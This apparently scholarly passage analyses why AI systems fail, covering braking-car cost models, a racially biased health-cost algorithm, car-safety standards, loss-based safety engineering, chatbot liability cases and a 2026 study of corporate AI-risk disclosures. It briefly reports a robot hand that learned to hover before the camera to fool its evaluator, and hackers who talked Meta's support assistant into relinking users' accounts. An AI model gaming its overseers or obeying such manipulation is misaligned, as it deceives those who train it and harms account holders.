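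A second car has the right costs, but its perception system reports a probability of only 0.005 for the same object. The expected cost comes out as 5 for carrying on and 9.95 for braking, so this car doesn't brake either. Better training would have raised the reported probability to 0.05 and the car would have stopped, so this is faulty learning. A third car has the right costs and the right probability, and its planner sends the command to brake, but a software bug loses it. All three collisions would look the same to a witness, but the third is faulty engineering, and neither a new objective nor more training data would have prevented it.

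A fourth car has the right costs and has learned perfectly, but this time the evidence really does support a probability of only 0.005 that the object is a person. The car carries on, and the object turns out to be a person. By the costs that we took to be right, the car made the better choice and was unlucky. Out of a thousand such objects, about five are people, so carrying on every time would cost 5 × 1000 = 5,000, while braking every time would cost 995 × 10 = 9,950. The test should therefore be whether a perfect learner would do harm *that the right objective would have avoided*. Without that condition, this car's objective would count as wrong because the car hurt somebody after learning perfectly.

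This version of the test requires someone to say how bad each error really is, and it can't settle disagreements about that. The example treats hitting a person as only a hundred times as bad as braking for nothing, but a pedestrian might reasonably say it is a million times as bad.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Health care provides a well-documented example of a wrong objective in a deployed system. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

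Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but these researchers had its inputs, predictions and objective, and the patients' later medical records. They studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital's system automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

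Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. To see how this affected who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

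The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, which it did about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts spending will underestimate the needs of people on whom hospitals spend less. As they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." The answer to the perfect-learning test is therefore yes, because even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would pass over sicker patients whose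 care cost less.

Obermeyer and colleagues also came close to running this test when they trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target alone almost doubled the share of Black patients in this group, which is strong evidence that the target was the main problem.

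The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. These numbers measure who missed out on help but not how much anyone's health suffered as a result.

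Cost was a reasonable thing to predict, since the programme was partly meant to save money, as Obermeyer and colleagues accept. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The company added that hospitals should use the score alongside other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In practice, doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

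Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in the same article whether the problem was the tool or the way the hospital had used it. She also said the tool was a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence, but that doesn't change the question. The algorithm's objective was good for forecasting a budget but wrong for finding the sickest patients. If Optum had sold it only for budgeting, the mistake would have been the hospital's. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so it is hard to blame the hospital alone.

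Soon after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth that such discriminatory results were unlawful "whether intentional or not". They told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the department said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

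However, under a new rule described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the department no longer uses disparate impact, meaning unequal effects regardless of intent, to identify discrimination under Title VI, a civil rights law. This probably makes it harder to challenge an algorithm like Optum's, which did not use race and which nobody seems to have designed to disadvantage Black patients.

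Designers can look for this kind of mistake before they release a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets on a small sample. The researchers tried it on the health-cost problem, using data from 1,024 patients (about 3% of what was available), and reported that it could pick out the least biased target.

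### Which data to imagine

MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps a catalogue of AI failures. Its page *Turning Lemons into Reflux* lists the health-care case under irrelevant data rather than as a wrong objective, because the spending records reflected a history of unequal care. The same page has another category for systems that do what their designers told them to. That category includes an algorithm that seemed to recognise skin cancer but had only learned to detect rulers, which appeared only in the photographs of cancerous lesions.

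The perfect-learning test suggests putting each case in the other category. More spending records would not have helped the health-care algorithm. The skin-cancer algorithm had a fine objective, to label lesions correctly, and it would have learned to ignore rulers from photographs taken in ordinary clinics. But this answer depends on which data we imagine. If the unlimited photographs came from the original source, rulers would appear in the same kinds of photographs as before, and a perfect learner would still use them.

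The test works only if the imagined data come from the conditions in which people will use the system and the target stays as the designer wrote it. If the target could change, someone could defend any objective by imagining better labels. For example, training the health-care algorithm to predict each patient's needs, using accurate records of those needs, would have fixed it, but would also have changed its objective.

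### Errors, faults and failures

Engineers had terms for these distinctions long before machine learning became common. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows the definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. An error is an incorrect state of the system, or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function or can't perform it within specified limits.

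Suppose the requirements for the braking car set $C$ at 1000, but a programmer types 50. The slip is an error, and the wrong number in the code is a fault. The fault may have no effect for months, until the car meets an object with a probability between 0.01 and 0.17 and fails to brake. Now suppose the requirements themselves set $C$ at 50. The car behaves the same way, but it is within its specified limits, so on a strict reading it has not failed. The perfect-learning test gives the same result in both cases because the program optimizes the wrong quantity. The difference matters to an engineer because the first case calls for better checking of the code and the second for a better decision about costs.

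Engineers don't all use these words in the same way. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put them in a different order: a fault, such as a design mistake, causes an error, which is an incorrect internal state, and the error may lead to a failure. They also define failure more broadly, as a departure from "explicitly specified or implicitly expected behavior". By that definition, the car with 50 in its requirements does fail, since everybody expected it to stop for people.

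Khlaaf emphasises that software failures are systematic, whereas many hardware failures are random. Engineers can measure how often a given type of brake hose bursts, and replacing a burst hose repairs the car. A wrong number in the software will cause the same mistake in every car running that software whenever the same conditions recur, until someone changes the design.

The car industry divides these problems between two standards, whose definitions Koopman and Widen set out. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, defined as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that can arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Such a weakness, called a functional insufficiency, can be an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are wrong or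 incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, where the system's technical abilities fall short. A circumstance such as low sun then triggers the dangerous behaviour. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a study of an emergency braking system for pedestrians, notes that a car can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

The examples in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) resemble the braking cars. Inadequate braking in a given scenario is an insufficiency of specification, and a poor obstacle-detection rate is a performance insufficiency.

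| Why the car did not brake | Cause | Term in the car industry |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements set $C$ at 50 | Wrong objective | Insufficiency of specification (ISO 21448) |
| Perception reported 0.005 instead of 0.05 | Faulty learning | Performance insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
| A bug lost the message to the brakes | Faulty engineering | Malfunction (ISO 26262) |

The match is imperfect because the ISO 21448 terms are broader. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) counts a radar's limited range as a performance insufficiency, though training could not extend it. It also counts a driving system's inability to handle uncommon motorway signs as an insufficiency of specification if its requirements omitted those signs, although its objective function might be correct. Koopman and Widen's more basic criticism is that ISO 21448 rests on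 the assumption that engineers can make a specification complete enough before deployment, which is a lot to assume for public roads.

### Mixed causes

One objection to sorting failures this way is that most harms have several causes, which can make blame hard to assign. Suppose a car following the braking rule has $C = 200$, which gives a threshold of about 0.048, and its perception assigns 0.04 to an object whose real probability is 0.05. The car doesn't brake, but it would have if the designers had corrected either the cost or the perception. Another car has $C = 50$ and assigns 0.005 to the same object. Correcting only the cost would not make it brake, because 0.005 is below even the right threshold of 0.01. Nor would correcting only the perception, because 0.05 is below the wrong threshold of 0.17. An investigator who asks of each defect whether the car would have braked without it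 would blame both defects in the first car and neither in the second.

The perfect-learning test gives one answer for each car, and both are misleading. With perfect learning, the first car would have stopped for this object, so its objective passes the test, even though its penalty for hitting a person is a fifth of what it should be. That mistake would show up with other objects, such as one with a 0.03 probability of being a person. The second car would have carried on even with perfect learning, so its objective fails the test, but the test doesn't show that its perception was also badly wrong. An objective can be wrong in general without having caused a particular collision, so an investigator needs to check for each separately.

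Even when there is only one cause, behaviour alone may not reveal it. We can rewrite the braking rule in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{C}.$$

With the right costs, the car brakes when the odds that the object is a person exceed 0.01. With $C = 50$, the odds must exceed 0.2, which is twenty times as high. A car with accurate perception and $C = 50$ therefore brakes for exactly the same objects as a car that has the right costs but always estimates the odds at one-twentieth of their true value. No number of test drives could tell the two cars apart, although the first needs a new cost and the second needs retraining.

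To find out which it is, investigators have to look inside the system, at the probability it recorded or the cost in its code. They also have to be careful about what they change when they replay an event. If they set $p = 1$, meaning the object is definitely a person, the car with $C = 50$ will brake, because in this model a wrong cost affects the decision only when $p$ is between 0 and 1. This doesn't show that perception was the problem, since no training could have produced certainty from the evidence the sensors had.

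An end-to-end network learns probabilities and costs together, if it represents them at all, so investigators may have no separate value to look up for either. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers don't set the parameters that determine such a network's behaviour. Investigators can still examine the training objective and the data, but they may be unable to tell which produced a particular decision.

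A wrong objective is even harder to tell from faulty learning when the objective is itself learned. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand whose reward function was learned from people's feedback. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it was grasping it. More feedback from the same camera would not have corrected this, so the objective was wrong. But a learned reward can also be inaccurate because it generalises poorly from too few examples, and then more feedback would help. In both cases the robot pursues a wrong objective, but for the people who trained the reward model, the second is faulty learning.

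Sometimes a system fails even though every component does its job, as when the two robotaxis gave way to each other at the bridge. Bloomfield and Rushby call such cases "system failures" and add that a fault in one component can also trigger one.

A robotaxi crash that Koopman and Widen describe shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart in practice. The car was following a long bus with a joint in the middle. Its sensors detected both halves, but its tracking system followed only the front half, and the car drove into the back of the bus. The cause could have been a tracking rule that made no allowance for jointed vehicles, training data with too few of them, or both. The software of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, which a later section examines, is similarly hard to classify.

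Statistics on causes don't resolve the problem either. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an analysis of reports to California's motor vehicle department. The analysis found that most disengagements (when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over) involved machine-learning systems for perception or for decisions and control. That category could include both wrong objectives and faulty learning.

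Investigators are usually more useful when they list every defect they find and work out which combination of repairs would have prevented the harm than when they name a single cause. The car with $C = 50$ and a reported probability of 0.005 needs two repairs, and if its makers carry out only one, it will drive into the next person in the same way.

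## Harm to society when the designer gets what it wanted

The perfect-learning test can't settle disagreements about how bad each error is. Suppose the makers of a car that brakes automatically really think hitting a pedestrian is only five times as bad as braking for nothing. If the car follows that weighting, drives on and hits someone, it has met its makers' standard, even though the pedestrian would weigh the errors differently.

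### The benevolent designer

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to measuring failure by what the designer wanted. They took three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed, found real cases for each, and looked for what the 2016 vocabulary left out. (They also read two fatal crashes, one involving Uber and one Tesla, as failures of oversight more than of perception, which later sections examine.)

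Raji and Dobbe object mainly to how Amodei and colleagues treat side effects. Amodei and colleagues treat a side effect as something the designer overlooked, so in their example the makers of a cleaning robot would have protected the vase if they had thought of it. Raji and Dobbe reply that a reward that benefits a system's builder is sometimes "inherently harmful to another population", and that the builder may know this and go ahead. They want researchers to stop relying on "an assumption of benevolent designer intent".

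The Netflix Prize is one example. In 2006 Netflix published a large set of its subscribers' film ratings, with the names removed, and offered a prize for better predictions of what people would like. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov soon showed how to identify some of the subscribers. A class action, *Doe v. Netflix*, followed in 2009, and in 2010 Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

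Netflix's subscribers could sue because American law gives unusually strong protection to records of the videos people watch. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without that law, because the contest was improving its product. They contrast this with screen addiction among young people, where companies faced less legal risk and had not yet changed their decisions much.

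The example supports the criticism, since the contest did what Netflix wanted while compromising its subscribers' privacy. It is a less convincing example of an AI system failing, because the harm came from people at Netflix publishing the data, not from the recommendation engine. Raji and Dobbe are aware of this, and argue that harms from building a system should count too. They mention the millions of faces that developers collect to train facial recognition, and the badly paid workers who label graphic images. These harms are real, but the broad sense of specification failure covers only what a deployed system does, not how people made it.

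Amodei and colleagues could also answer that they meant to define only one class of harm. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but using it to measure how safe a system is causes a problem, because under that measure a designer who cares about fewer things has fewer ways to fail. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety requirements for public spaces and sensitive uses need agreement among everyone with a stake in them, and that a small group of developers and entrepreneurs shouldn't decide them alone.

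### Starting from losses

Safety engineers have an older approach that doesn't begin with the designer's wishes. It owes a great deal to Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work also led to system theoretic process analysis, the method used to analyze the two robotaxis on the bridge. In the mailing-list discussion that Alexander contributed to, Matthew Squair recalled advice that he believed came from her book *Safeware*. The advice was that engineers should judge safety by what people want, not by what they have specified, because the specification can always be wrong.

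*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) sets out the approach. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance on a benchmark.) Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent. An accident is an event that causes one of these losses, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to one. Neither definition requires a broken component or a plan that went wrong.

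For a robotaxi, the company might start by listing injuries, damaged property and the loss of its operating permit. In Leveson's method, a loss can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, so the company should also ask the fire department, which would probably add "a fire crew arrives late". The engineers then look for hazards that could lead to each loss, such as a robotaxi stopped in a lane with a fire engine behind it. From this hazard they derive a requirement, for example that the car or a remote operator must clear the lane within thirty seconds. Finally, they look for ways the car could break the requirement, including ways it could do so while every component works correctly. Once a late fire crew is on the list of losses, the delays that robotaxis caused in San Francisco count as accidents, even if the companies cared only about avoiding collisions.

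Kroll and colleagues use past disasters to argue that AI developers need this wider view. Researchers who looked closely at catastrophes commonly thought to be unforeseeable found that people inside the organisations had often known the risks, but that money, schedules or politics had kept anyone from acting on them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. At Chernobyl, operators put off a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift didn't recognise the danger they were in. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test by the risk department showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, so the department changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank suffered a run.

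In all these cases, the organisation was getting what it wanted, whether a launch, electricity or profit, until shortly before the disaster. Someone who measured failure by the organisation's intentions would have seen little wrong. If the list of losses includes the crew's death, a cold launch counts as a hazard before anyone is hurt.

Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI companies, such as treating benchmark scores as proof of safety and giving safety reviewers no power to stop a release. They also discuss the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but didn't see that using cost as a proxy for illness hid it. If they had started from the loss "a very sick patient misses out on help", they would have had a reason to compare the scores with illness as well as spending.

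One weakness of the argument is that Kroll and colleagues picked their cases because disaster followed. Organisations also ignore plenty of warnings that come to nothing, and nobody holds an inquiry into those, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often an ignored warning ends in a loss. They still show that an organisation can meet its own goals while a serious loss to other people is on the way, and the argument against designer intent depends only on this.

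Under a loss-based definition, what counts as failure depends heavily on who lists the losses. Kroll and colleagues give the example of "site reliability engineering" at large technology platforms. Engineers define losses such as downtime and missing data, and agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds its budget, the team delays new features. This works well, but the listed losses are ones that cost the company money. A company could follow the same process perfectly without listing any loss to people outside it. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

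An accident still has to meet the earlier condition to count as a failure of the car: some feasible change to the design would have prevented it. Loss alone is not enough, because even a man who throws himself in front of a robotaxi suffers a loss.

### Harm to the designer, to society, or to both

In the broad sense, specification failure covers unintended behaviour that harms the objectives of either the designer or society. A narrower definition could require harm to the designer's objectives, to society's, or to both. Four real cases show how much this choice affects what counts as a failure.

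In April 2026, hackers used ordinary text messages to persuade Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, then took over the accounts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the victims included everyday users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House account. The hackers defaced some accounts with pro-Iranian messages and offered others for sale. This harmed both people outside the company and Meta itself, which had built the assistant to help users recover their accounts. Lin and colleagues would class the event as a security breach, but the assistant's behaviour was still unintended.

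In the second case, a chatbot cost its owner money. Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after his grandmother died in November 2022, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could book first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. He later learned from employees that the airline didn't allow this (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The lawyer Kirsten Thompson reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

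Strictly speaking, the tribunal did not enforce a contract. But the result was much as if it had held the airline to a bargain that the airline never wanted to offer. It's a case of harm to the designer's side only from that point on. Before the ruling, Moffatt bore the loss, and the ruling moved it to Air Canada. (If Air Canada bought the chatbot from another firm, the loser was the deployer, which the broad definition doesn't mention. It makes sense to read "designer" as including the deployer here.)

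A purer example would be a customer who gains from a chatbot's mistake. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports on Robert Brown, who turned down a warranty company's first offer and asked in the chat window for "the maximum payout of $3,000.00". The chatbot agreed. If the company pays, Brown gets what he asked for and only the company is worse off.

The third case is the reverse. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, press freedom. There is no sign that Google lost anything. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not warn investors of any such risk before or after the changes, which is weak evidence that it didn't see the event as a loss.

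Cases with no harm to anyone are harder to find, since people rarely record them. In August 2023, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted a two-toned image that some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. Snap said a glitch had caused the post, and it fixed the problem. The behaviour was clearly unintended and the damage was slight, but Allmendinger and colleagues still recorded psychological harm because some users reported confusion and "even horror".

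| Case | Harm to the designer's or deployer's objectives | Harm to society's objectives | Failure if either is enough | Failure if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air Canada's chatbot, after the ruling | Yes | Little | Yes | No |
| Google's search change in Turkey | None apparent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Snapchat's stray image | Little | Little | No | No |

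Requiring both kinds of harm is the worst option, because a company could then stop a failure from counting as one by finding a way to profit from it. Requiring harm to the designer has the defect that Raji and Dobbe describe. Requiring harm to society is more defensible, since one could argue that Air Canada's loss of $650.88 matters only to Air Canada. But an engineer at the airline would certainly want to call the chatbot's answer a failure and fix it, and the same fault could mislead another grieving passenger. Accepting either kind of harm is therefore the most useful choice. However, it puts a small refund in the same category as a threat to a country's press, so anyone who keeps a record of failures should also record whom each one harmed.

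The word "unintended" in the broad definition raises a further problem. Suppose Google's engineers wanted the new algorithm to rank certain kinds of site lower, and it did. The system's *behaviour* was then intended, so the broad definition, read literally, excludes the case, however bad the effect on Turkish journalism. Whether the system failed would still depend on the designer's intention, and Raji and Dobbe's criticism would apply to this definition too.

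Applying "unintended" to the harm solves this problem. The search change then counts as a failure unless someone at Google meant to hurt the outlets. If someone did, it is the same kind of case as the patrol car that knocks down trespassers. That would be worse than a failure, and the remedy would be to change the company's aims.

### Where society's objectives could come from

A sceptic will say that "society's objective" has no definite content. An engineer can look up the penalty that a car's software assigns to hitting a person, but no such record exists of what society wants. People disagree about how fast cars should go and which news they ought to see. Anyone who claims to speak for society could then call any system a failure.

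This objection is partly right, but it applies to designers too. The engineers, the product manager and the retailer in the delivery-van example wanted different things, but we could still work out whose decision caused the close passes. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) suggests looking at how people come to agree on what a system is for, whom they include, and what they do when their first statement of the problem proves inadequate. We get different answers from the law, regulators, affected people and aggregated preferences.

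Law is the obvious place to start, because it is public and a legislature has usually agreed to it. But it can leave a lot open, as the speed-limit experiment mentioned earlier showed. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti ran the experiment, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered the presentation of their paper at Stanford Law School. They gave 52 programmers the speed limits and a record of a real car's speed over a commute of about an hour. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to detect violations and issue tickets.

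In an experiment on automated speeding enforcement, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. They differed this much even though speeding ought to be one of the easiest offences to automate. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the experiment, explains that strict-liability offences such as speeding require no proof of what the driver knew or intended.

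If a sensor takes one reading per second and a driver stays slightly above the limit for ten minutes, one programmer might count a single offence and another 600. A third might allow a margin of a few kilometres per hour, as many police officers do, and issue no ticket. The statute sets the limit but doesn't define where one offence ends and the next begins. When the researchers gave one group a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

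The experiment shows that someone has to make many small choices to turn a law into a working program, and that programmers will make them differently if nobody makes them first. These programmers had no legal training, and judges might have agreed more closely. The law still settles some cases, since on any sensible reading a driver who never exceeds the limit gets no ticket.

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* argues that designers should rely on broad legal standards whose meaning courts have developed over many cases. In its example, an AI financial adviser told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement gambles, and one told to maximise her chance of a comfortable minimum builds her a fortune on paper that she can't sell without destroying its value. A legal duty to act in her interests would rule out both. But the adviser could also make her rich by betting that certain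 shares will fall and then causing a plane crash that lowers their price. A duty to the client doesn't protect the passengers, so designers also need legal standards that protect third parties.

The law also has gaps, and greater harms don't necessarily get more protection. Congress passed a law strongly protecting Americans' video rental records in 1988 after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. When Raji and Dobbe compared the two issues, no similar scandal had led to a law on screen addiction.

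Courts are still working out the rules for AI. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a court in Hamm, Germany, held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's statements and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, which is consistent with the Canadian ruling. In China, however, a chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus, insisted it was right, and offered to bet 100,000 yuan on it. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports the Hangzhou Internet Court's decision that such promises don't express legal intent. The facts differ, since Liang was using a general AI platform and Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. Still, whether a chatbot's false promise harms the customer or the company depends partly on the court.

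Many such disputes never reach a court. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot gave a customer a code for 80% off. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, but the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the sale.

Regulators can set more specific requirements than legislatures, such as how long a robotaxi may block a lane, and can revise them as they learn. But they depend heavily on what companies tell them. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX needed little further evidence because it had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the passenger aircraft had important differences, which Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Regulators also have limited remits. A competition authority might look into Google's power over Turkish news sites, but it would examine the effect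 on competition, not whether voters were well informed.

The people a system affects often notice losses that nobody else would list. An error can look tolerable on average to those who don't bear it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip. Most are far less accurate on darker skin, but earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert until 2021.

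Participation can work, as it did at Wikipedia. Community members tested early versions of ORES, a set of models that help to judge the quality of edits, then tuned its settings and relabelled its training data, which resolved many biases and errors. But Kroll and colleagues cite research by Kallina and colleagues (2025) on the American AI industry, which found that companies mostly collected commercially relevant concerns, usually started late in development, and rarely included affected people who weren't users (for a robotaxi, these would be pedestrians).

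Aggregating everyone's preferences would seem fairer, because nobody has to choose whom to invite. Dean and colleagues describe a strand of AI safety research that hopes to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, which lets designers avoid deciding for themselves which values are at stake. Combining the preferences is harder. Suppose a robotaxi is confused by roadworks and can stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or carry on slowly. Three groups of equal size rank the options like this:

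| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency crews | Carry on | Pull over | Stop |
| Cyclists, who don't want it crossing their lane | Stop | Carry on | Pull over |
| Nervous passengers | Pull over | Stop | Carry on |

Emergency crews and cyclists prefer carrying on to pulling over, so carrying on wins that vote by two to one. By the same margin, crews and passengers choose pulling over rather than stopping, and cyclists and passengers choose stopping rather than carrying on. Every option loses to another, so the car has no majority choice to follow. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century. A designer can avoid it by scoring how strongly each group feels, but then has to decide how a cyclist's fear compares with a fire crew's delay, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

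All three groups would still rank running someone over as worse than any of these options. Society's objectives therefore rule out some outcomes and leave others open, and a definition of failure can use the parts people agree on without settling the rest. In practice, such a definition relies on law and regulation to set the minimum, and on affected people to identify losses that the minimum leaves out. Aggregated preferences are most useful for choices where no option does anyone serious harm.

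The Turkish case is more open to dispute. The outlets would immediately say what they had lost, but readers' clicks might favour the new search results, and a designer who learned preferences from clicks would then see an improvement. Anyone who thinks a country needs an independent press has good reason to call the change a failure, but they are relying on a value that clicks don't measure.

### What companies tell their investors

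If harm to society usually also harmed the company responsible, the choice between these standards would matter less in practice, because companies would have their own reasons to watch for such harm. Some economists expect that fines, lawsuits and lost customers will eventually make companies bear the harm they cause. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues tested part of this idea by checking which AI harms companies tell their investors about.

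Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Harm to others is material only if it also threatens the company. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of them. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

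They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or lack of robustness. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's next filing mentioned a risk of the same type, or if the company reported the incident itself.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the coding. It followed written instructions and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and a human coder checked 100. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would produce by chance:

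$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share they would be expected to agree on by chance. If two coders agree on 91% of labels and chance alone would give 10%, kappa is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement between Opus and the human coder was 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on a separate sample of 100 passages from filings. Agreement between the two models was 0.88–0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.76–0.83 on who suffered the harm and 0.66–0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. These figures are good, and the main result depends mostly on the type of risk, where the models' agreement was high. The two models come from the same developer and may share some mistakes, so the human check is more reassuring, even though it covered only a small part of the data.

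For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident. Disclosure varied widely by kind of harm. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% (533 of 796) of "system failures", which included security vulnerabilities, false or misleading information and lack of robustness. They did so for only 2% (4 of 169) of "social system harms", which covered damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. They disclosed it for none of the 65 incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, which included the Turkish incident.

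Chance seems to explain only part of the gap in prior disclosure between system failures and social system harms. Companies may list more types of technical risk, which would make technical incidents match more often by luck. The researchers therefore shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison a thousand times. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also held within companies, at 52 percentage points among the 13 that had incidents of both kinds, compared with 61 across the whole sample.

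The gap narrows when the risks are sorted into broader categories. When the researchers used seven domains instead of the 24 types, the share of social system harms that went undisclosed fell from 98% to 58%, while the figure for system failures stayed at 33%. They defend the finer sorting because a warning about inaccurate chatbots shouldn't count as a warning about harm to the press. That is reasonable, but it means the 2% disclosure rate counts only warnings about the specific type of harm. Many of the same companies had warned investors about AI in some other way.

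A match between an incident and a company's risk disclosures can mean very little, because the disclosure may be very general. Microsoft had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and this counted as a match for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. In a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type companies had disclosed both before and after the incident, nearly half matched only a general sentence like this. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

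The categories "system failures" and "social system harms" do not separate harm to companies from harm to everyone else, since the system failures include Tesla crashes that have killed people. Companies' risk disclosures separate the two standards more directly, though this is a smaller finding. For 383 incidents in the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations, companies had disclosed the type of risk at some point. In 245 of these, the relevant passages described only harm to the company, such as liability or damage to its reputation.

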